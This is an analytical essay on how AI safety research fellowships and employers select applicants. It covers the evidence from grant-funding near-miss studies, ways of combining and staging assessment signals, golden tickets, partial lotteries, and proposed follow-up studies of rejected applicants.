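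The test is less strict than it looks, because it can make the losers look much better even when failure has improved nobody. Suppose that 60% of winners stay, regardless of how good they are, and that only the best 50% of losers stay. Removing the worst sixth of the remaining winners leaves 50% of each group. If quality follows a bell curve, the remaining winners then average 0.3 standard deviations above the original group's mean, and the remaining losers average 0.8.

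In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated both studies on 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Among applicants near the funding line who later reapplied, the losers again had more citations than the winners in the years between their two applications. The difference disappeared when the researchers included those who never reapplied. One of the study's reviewers noted that even the first result seemed to come from a single funder, in Austria. The advantage of the NIH's narrow losers therefore probably came at least partly from differences in who stayed in research. A fellowship that followed up only the rejected applicants who were still visible in the field would introduce the same bias.

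The advantage in later funding held up better, but it was much smaller than in the Netherlands. Among all early-career applicants, 26% of winners later won a further grant, compared with 15% of non-winners who later won one. Near the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, and with only 1,699 people, even that gap could be chance. So most of the 11-point difference seems to come from funders choosing people who were already more likely to win later grants. Some of it could also reflect a larger benefit from winning for applicants far above the cutoff, which this comparison can't detect. A statistical model of all the applications suggested that winners did better later because they applied more often, not because reviewers favored them.

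Another recent study used a weaker method on a group more like fellowship finalists. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) compared 408 winners of early-career awards from the UK's Medical Research Council with 406 people who had reached the final stage and lost. There was no sharp cut-off, so the study weighted the two groups to match on age, earlier publications, earlier funding and other recorded facts. Weighting can't correct for anything the panel noticed that wasn't recorded. Winners raised more research money afterwards but didn't publish more or get more citations overall. Winning was associated with more citations for women but not for men, though the difference between the two effects is only about 1.7 times its standard error.

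All these awards gave money to people who already had doctorates, whereas a fellowship gives beginners a mentor and three months of close supervision. That could plausibly improve their research more than a grant does. The studies show that being selected can change a person's career without changing their research, but they can't show how much of alumni success comes from a fellowship's training.

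### No comparable study of an alignment fellowship

No alignment fellowship has published a comparison like these. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, checked 17 programmes, including MATS, ERA and the Anthropic Fellows programme. None had published outcomes for a comparison group or for rejected applicants. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. ML4Good, which runs training camps and wasn't among the 17, published an impact assessment in response. The assessment had no comparison group either, but ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next cohort.

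Thomas-Walters suspects that programmes may be reporting the results of their selection as if they were results of their training. One piece of evidence is that 30% of alumni in the 2024 MATS survey said they would have come without a stipend. They were clearly committed, but they may have been willing to come unpaid because they expected to learn something they couldn't learn elsewhere. In the same survey, 78% said that one of their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. MATS combined those two answers, so readers can't tell how many alumni thought it probable.

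Funders have other evidence, but it has similar gaps. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, whose author works at Coefficient Giving, cites surveys and conversations in which people now working on AI risk say earlier programmes greatly influenced them. This evidence leaves out participants who left the field. Ryan Kidd of MATS says Coefficient Giving has also investigated MATS's impact in detail several times, but it hasn't published the results.

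Kidd also argues that MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants and tries to get them into the field faster, and that its main aim is not to get people hired who otherwise wouldn't have been. High alumni placement would then be mostly a result of selection, as in the first invented programme, and the benefit of MATS would be that people start work sooner. Thomas-Walters replies that a near-miss study could measure this too, by comparing how long each group took to find a first role.

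Rejected applicants also have other options. Kidd wrote some years ago, when MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers. Some will have joined another fellowship, since 21.5% of the people in Clay's dataset had done more than one. A study comparing applicants MATS narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected would therefore partly compare MATS with other fellowships, and could find a small effect even if fellowships in general help a great deal.

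Sample size is a bigger obstacle. MATS could compare the 63 or so people on its summer 2026 waiting list with the 63 lowest-ranked people it admitted. If about 70% of the combined group ended up in the field, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 23 percentage points between the two groups, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. With five cohorts of that size, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 10 points. Each stream also ranks its own applicants, so there are dozens of small cut-offs instead of one.

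Some programme staff object that the study would look at the wrong people. One person who rates applicants for ML4Good thinks that the best three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that no rejected applicant is comparable to them. Thomas-Walters answers that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to have entered the field without help. Both points are reasonable, but they concern the programme's value more than how well it selects people. To test selection, a fellowship would need outcomes for applicants at every score.

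The closest thing to such a test is a much cruder retrospective exercise, cited by Thomas-Walters and collected by a writer known as LawrenceC. A senior researcher compared early and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers on a ten-point scale. The average rating barely changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. If each set of ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, that implies a correlation of about 0.58, which would be high for a forecast. But the same person made both judgments and may have been slow to revise first impressions. The two junior researchers who turned out strongest were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

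## How fellowships and employers could choose under this uncertainty

Neither fellowships nor employers can forecast research careers well, but they should choose differently because a mistake affects an employer for longer. A fellowship that picks the wrong person loses a few months of a mentor's time, while an employer may have a weak researcher on staff for years.

Suppose a selector estimates that applicant A is one standard deviation above the average applicant in research ability, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around that estimate. For applicant B, who is new to the field, the estimate is 0.7 with a standard deviation of 1. B has a 10% chance of being at least two standard deviations above average, compared with 2% for A, but also a 24% chance of being below average, compared with 2% for A. An employer hiring directly should usually take A, but a fellowship should often take B, because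 it ends after a fixed term and by then someone has seen B do research. Employers can then hire from the fellows. Anthropic reports that more than 35% of its past fellows later joined the company full-time to work on AI safety.

Applicants whose ability is uncertain need supervision. MATS had nearly as many mentors as fellows in summer 2026, so a typical mentor took one fellow and couldn't spread the risk. The programme can spread it by steering these applicants towards mentors who take several fellows. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, also describes senior people as scarce, though it found many of the available sources outdated or unreliable. More mentors wouldn't remove every limit, because some larger organisations told MATS in interviews that they had room to grow but couldn't get approval for more staff.

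### Combining and staging signals

Suppose a fellowship has an application score with a validity of 0.3 and a work test with a validity of 0.4. If the two are uncorrelated, their squared validities add, so together they have a validity of 0.5 (the square root of 0.3² + 0.4²). The best weighting of the application score to the work test is 3 to 4, but equal weights still yield 0.495. If the two correlate at 0.5, the best combination has a validity of only 0.42, hardly better than the work test alone. A test that measures something new can therefore improve selection more than a better version of a test the fellowship already has.

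Giving everyone a work test is expensive. In the earlier example of 2,000 applicants and 100 places, the fellowship could give it only to people with the best application scores, then choose among them on both signals:

| Applicants who take the work test | Average of the 100 chosen, in standard deviations above the applicant mean | Of the 100 best on both signals, number who never take the test |
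|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | |
| 200 | 0.86 | 52 |
| 400 | 0.96 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 7 |
| 2,000 | 1.03 | 0 |

The gain shrinks because the first cut removes some people who would have done very well on the test and leaves the fellowship fewer people to choose among. With 200 people left for 100 places, it can reject only half of them. But the people who replace the strong candidates lost in the first cut are nearly as good. Testing 400 people gets about five sixths of the benefit of testing everyone, with a fifth as many tests, and testing the last 1,000 adds almost nothing.

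Once a fellowship is testing about four people for each place, it gains more from using spare assessor hours to mark each test a second time than from testing more people. Second marking also takes up fewer applicants' evenings. If two assessors' marks for the same test correlate at 0.5, averaging them raises the test's validity from 0.40 to 0.46. Marking 400 tests twice would then produce a group that averages 1.04, while marking 800 tests once would produce 1.01. Marking 400 tests twice would even do slightly better than marking all 2,000 once.

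All this favors a loose first screen that removes the weakest applicants without trying to rank the rest. MATS sent its streams more than six applicants per offer in summer 2026, which is about right on this reasoning. The main risk is rejecting applicants for falling below a fixed cutoff on a single score. In MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?*, streams ranked 18% of applicants whose application score was below the median but who were above it on at least two other signals, compared with 17% of those with a good application score and at most one other strength. MATS's summary says the low scorers had only a small chance, but in its table they did at least as well as the other group. Any cutoff should therefore apply to the combined evidence when the other evidence is already available.

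The same analysis shows how easily a combination of signals can look better than it is. For each of 791 applicants, MATS counted how many of five signals were above the median, including the application score and the coding and research-taste tests. Streams ranked 9% of applicants with none above the median and 67% of those with all five, but only 24 people were in the top group. Over the whole pool, the count had an AUC of 0.68, the same as the application score alone. Five signals of that strength would reach about 0.76 if they didn't overlap. Some of the shortfall is probably due to overlap, and some comes from counting, which treats a person just above the median like the best applicant in the pool. Half the applicants also hadn't taken the taste test, so they couldn't get five out of five. A weighted sum that allows for missing tests would be a fairer test of combining signals.

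### More than one judge

Second opinions are useful only if judges form them separately. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes a study in which two panels scored the same 65 grant proposals. After discussion, the two panels' scores agreed no better than the plain averages of their members' earlier scores. A fellowship could probably average its judges' scores without holding a meeting.

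The number of judges needed is less clear. Wang cites another study, of 280 grant applications, in which adding reviewers beyond the fourth barely improved predictions of the funding board's decisions. Predicting a board's decisions is easier than forecasting research, though, and Forscher's group estimated that it takes 12 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. No fellowship can have 12 mentors assess each applicant. Having two or three assess each finalist is realistic, and it would catch cases in which one mentor misread an application.

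Averaging makes sense when judges want the same thing, but alignment mentors often want different things. According to MATS, interpretability streams in summer 2026 put most weight on mathematics and research skills, while streams working on the control and oversight of AI systems valued software engineering and soft skills. A single set of weights may suit none of them. MATS suggests giving each family of streams its own advisory score, which is sensible as long as mentors set the weights by thinking about what the work requires. Fitting the weights to past rankings would only automate the mentors' past preferences.

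Structured scoring also has drawbacks. Mentors have to agree on what each mark means, applicants learn what earns marks, and a rubric leaves out strengths that its designers didn't anticipate.

### Places for unusual applicants

One answer to that last problem is to let a single reviewer admit an applicant the others would reject. Funders call this a golden ticket. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given each reviewer one such vote per round since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. Supporters argue that averaging reviewers' scores works against proposals whose strengths only one reviewer has noticed.

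Wang tested that argument on 10,625 papers that a machine learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. The test compared choosing papers by their average score with choosing papers that had a lone supporter, measured by how far the highest score stood above the second highest after adjusting for the average. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers, those with the best averages would have ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in later citations than those with a lone supporter (95% confidence interval 4.35 to 11.09). The papers with a lone supporter did about as well as rejected papers picked at random. Wang also compared 698 pairs of rejected papers from the same year with the same average and number of reviewers, in which only one paper had a score good enough for acceptance. That score made no visible difference to citations (0.17 points, −2.60 to 2.76).

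This is fairly strong evidence that one high score among low ones is mostly noise, but weaker evidence about golden tickets. Golden tickets are meant to find rare successes, while Wang measured average citations, which were missing for three in ten of the papers. No reviewer in the data had a golden ticket, and a reviewer who gets only one may base the choice on something the scores don't show. At ARPA-E, a US agency for energy research, programme directors choose projects themselves and tend to favor those that divide reviewers. Wang cites a study that found no significant reduction in the projects' short-term performance from this practice.

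Fellowships have an advantage over conferences because they can require a mentor who insists on an unusual applicant to supervise that person. Agreeing to supervise someone for three months is a much more serious endorsement than giving them a high score. So it seems reasonable to let mentors overrule the central score for their own places, but much less reasonable to let advisers overrule it for another mentor's places.

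Programmes could also reserve a few places for people working on rival research agendas. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, treats the projects on four fellowships' public lists as bets about which agendas the next researchers should learn. A programme that fills every place by average rating bets mostly on the agendas its judges currently favour, and reserving some places for a minority agenda limits the damage if the majority is wrong. However, somebody has to decide which agendas qualify, and a reserved place protects a bad idea as well as a neglected good one. Citations can't settle whether reserving places works, since they measure what the field already values. Because supervisors are so scarce, a programme can reserve only a few places, and it needs a mentor who works on the minority agenda and is willing to fill them.

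### Drawing lots in the middle

Several funders now choose by lottery among applications that reviewers consider good enough. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council among them.

In 2022 the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences in the UK, began a trial of awarding small grants of up to £10,000 partly by lottery. Its fellows check each application against a quality threshold, about 60% pass, and a draw decides among those. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the number of applicants rose by about 70% and that the trial has been extended to 2028. According to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior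 scholars* (2025), the share of applicants who were not white rose from 25% to 35%, and their share of awards rose from 19% to 34%. If their success rate relative to other applicants had stayed the same, their share of awards would have reached only about 27%. So roughly half the rise in their share of awards came from the change in who applied, which the Academy's chief executive had not expected, and half came from their higher relative success rate.

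There was no comparison group, and other things may have changed over those years. The Academy also doesn't yet know how the research turned out. For a fellowship that already gets 2,200 applications, a 70% rise would have benefits, but it would also mean screening about 1,500 more applications.

The Volkswagen Foundation's experiment says more about quality. Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, describes how it worked from 2017 in a scheme for risky research ideas:

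1. Staff cut each round's applications to a shortlist of 80 to 120.
2. A jury removed those it thought unfit for funding and picked the best 15 to 20.
3. The foundation put all the fundable proposals into a drum, including the jury's favorites, and drew the same number again.

In both groups, 60% of projects led to publications. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), a summary of a talk by the foundation's programme director, adds that patents and later careers were similar. The foundation concludes that it lost no quality. That is plausible, but four rounds would give only 60 to 80 projects in each group, enough to detect a gap of 20-odd percentage points but not one of 10. The lottery also included the jury's favorites, which narrowed any gap, and publishing something is a low bar for a scheme that was looking for breakthroughs.

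Critics told the foundation that quality must always decide and that anything else is arbitrary. *A Principled Approach* objects more precisely that a draw among everyone above a threshold can fund one proposal and reject another that is clearly better. Many funders reduce this problem by accepting the top group outright and drawing lots only in the middle, but then a small change in score at the edge of a group can sharply change a proposal's chance. In an example from *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026), two proposals have even odds of winning a single award. When a third proposal's score rises slightly, it enters the draw and its chance jumps from zero to one in three. Letting the odds rise gradually with the score avoids this jump but is harder to explain to applicants.

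The middle band of applicants may be wider than selectors think. Wang cites an Australian analysis that simulated different draws of reviewers for 2,705 grant applications. Of the 620 funded applications, 59% would sometimes have lost, and only 9% of all the applications won every time. A fellowship with several scores per applicant could run the same simulation and draw lots among the applicants whose result changes with the reviewers.

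Filling only some places by lottery would lower the average quality of fellows slightly. Suppose a fellowship whose selection process has a validity of 0.5 fills 90 of its 100 places with the top-ranked applicants and draws the other ten at random from the next 210. The average fellow would fall from 1.03 to 1.01 standard deviations above the applicant mean. Mentors might still object, since each works with a particular fellow rather than an average one. Limiting the draw to applicants a mentor has already called acceptable would address most of that concern.

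Applicants seem to mind selection by lottery less than one might expect. The Academy's chief executive said that unsuccessful applicants could tell their universities they had passed the quality test and been unlucky. But one evaluator of the Volkswagen scheme thought its winners escaped stigma mainly because the foundation is so well known. A new fellowship would therefore do better not to reveal who was chosen by lottery.

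### Evaluations that travel with the fellow

Unlike admissions committees, employers choosing among former fellows can draw on the knowledge of mentors who have already supervised the candidates for months. Mentors currently share much of this knowledge in private conversations, which helps fellows whose mentors are well connected. A standard written evaluation from every mentor, which employers asked MATS for, would spread the knowledge more evenly.

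Such evaluations could easily become useless. A mentor who knows that an employer will read the form has an incentive to be generous, and the MATS ratings suggest that one overall impression affects every mark. It would help to ask for comparisons, such as where the fellow ranks among everyone the mentor has supervised, or which of two fellows chose better experiments. A second observer would also help. Fellows on Astra, a fellowship run by the research centre Constellation, meet both a senior expert and a research manager every week, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. If both filled in the form separately, the programme would learn how closely two people who saw the same work agree, and employers would get a figure they could trust more than either opinion alone.

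Programmes can share evaluations too widely. An applicant who blogs as yeedrag reports that Astra accepted the same coding score and references as MATS, which saved hours. But if every programme relies on the same score, one poor test result hurts an applicant everywhere, and an applicant whom one programme misjudges is less likely to be assessed fairly by the next. Evaluations should probably be dated and expire after a year or two, since early-career researchers change quickly.

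Permanent employers can then be stricter than fellowships without excluding unusual people. They can read the evaluation, give a short work test of their own, and offer a paid trial only to the few candidates they are still unsure about. Giving everyone a long trial would leave too little supervision for each trial to be informative.

### Two studies a programme could run

Nearly every open question about alignment fellowships depends on what happened to the people they turned away, and the easiest remedy is to follow those people up. MATS's second stage removed 892 empirical applicants in summer 2026. Looking them all up at ten minutes each would take about 150 hours. A random sample of 200 would be quicker and large enough to measure common outcomes, such as working in the field at all. But it would be too small to answer the most interesting question, how many outstanding applicants the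 cut removed. The earlier estimate was between 12 and 24, depending on the score's validity. The sample would be expected to include about three of them at the low end and five at the high end, too small a difference to detect reliably.

Successful people are easier to find, so when people apply, the programme should ask all of them for permission to contact them two years later, and then count how many it cannot trace.

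Drawing lots for some places allows a cleaner study. Comparing fellows admitted on merit with fellows admitted by lot shows whether the ranking predicted performance, since both groups got the same training. The Volkswagen Foundation made this comparison. Comparing people who won the draw with people who lost it shows what the fellowship itself adds, without the doubts that surround near-miss studies. Mentors and later assessors shouldn't know how each fellow was admitted.

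Because each mentor chooses separately, each could hold a draw for their last place. The mentor would name two applicants they would be equally glad to take, and a coin flip would decide between them. A hundred such pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point gap between winners and losers in the share who end up in the field, and three cohorts of that size would lower the detectable gap to about 10 points. Many mentors have only one place, so the coin flip would decide who fills it, and some would refuse. Losers who find a place elsewhere must still be counted as losers, which dilutes the measured effect but keeps the groups equivalent.

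A programme with unexpected money could also admit more people than usual and see how the extra ones do. Wang describes how a US stimulus package let the national heart institute fund 165 grants that had missed its normal cutoff, alongside 458 that had met it. The extra grants received about as many citations per dollar as the others.

Programmes have a reason not to publish disappointing results. In Research on Research Institute slides on funders' experiments, Stafford (2025) asks funders to declare the main outcome and the analysis in advance and to commit to publishing whatever they find. A fellowship would therefore decide beforehand whether to measure success by jobs, papers or blind judgments of the work. Otherwise its staff will be tempted to report whichever of the three looks best.

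### How other programmes choose in late 2026

The larger fellowships select people in similar ways. Since early 2025 Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows for four months each, and over 65% have published work from the fellowship. It cares much more about the ability to execute research than about credentials, and doesn't require a PhD, earlier machine learning experience or papers. For its January 2027 cohort, Anthropic planned an application, assessments and interviews, and might ask for references later. When OpenAI (2026) announced a safety fellowship in April, it also put research ability, technical judgment and execution ahead of credentials, but it required referees' contact details from the start. Constellation screens applicants to Astra, gives them a coding test and checks their references, and then uses work tests followed by an interview. It encourages applicants to name a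 referee from its own network, whose judgments it knows how to interpret, but this puts people without contacts there at a disadvantage.

None of these programmes has published how well its selection stages predict anything, and an applicant's experience can differ sharply between them. Yeedrag spent about 60 hours applying to seven programmes, including 22 on MATS and three and a half on ERA. MATS rejected yeedrag despite full marks on the coding test, while Astra, ERA and SPAR (an unpaid online programme) all made offers. Astra's process included a five-hour task in which applicants got a topic, formed hypotheses, ran experiments and prepared a presentation. One person's results prove little, but they are what we would expect if selection is as noisy as the evidence from conferences and grant panels suggests. They also give applicants a good reason to try several programmes.

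Employers expect the skills they select for to change. In the MATS interviews, organisations predicted less demand for junior technical execution within two to five years, and more for research taste and the ability to direct AI systems. They had noticed that senior engineers get more out of AI tools because they can recognise badly designed generated code, which juniors often accept. Africa (2026) goes further in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, arguing that AI is rapidly automating execution, that the bottleneck is now turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter, and that the field should stop funding implementation capacity.

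Job advertisements have changed less than predictions about which skills will matter. Anthropic and OpenAI still explicitly ask for execution, and Constellation requires strong Python but lists research taste only as something some mentors prefer. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, more than ten hiring managers said they mainly lacked people who could lead work independently, which takes both execution and research taste. Weronika (2026) found that 43% of 3,654 AI safety job postings called for research skills and 21% for software engineering, but the count combines three years, so it can't show whether demand shifted.

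The meaning of execution has clearly changed. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) advertised jobs on the Google DeepMind team that works on the safety of advanced AI. Google DeepMind lets candidates use coding agents in all its engineering interviews and expects most of those who don't to fail. It mostly wants to know how productive someone will be with these tools.

A fellowship choosing people today for work they will do in 2028 has some reason to give more weight to research taste, though it shouldn't give it too much yet. Africa expected human judgment about research directions to stay indispensable for at least 18 months, but in the TasteVal experiment a model already chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. No fellowship has yet shown that its test of taste predicts who does good research.
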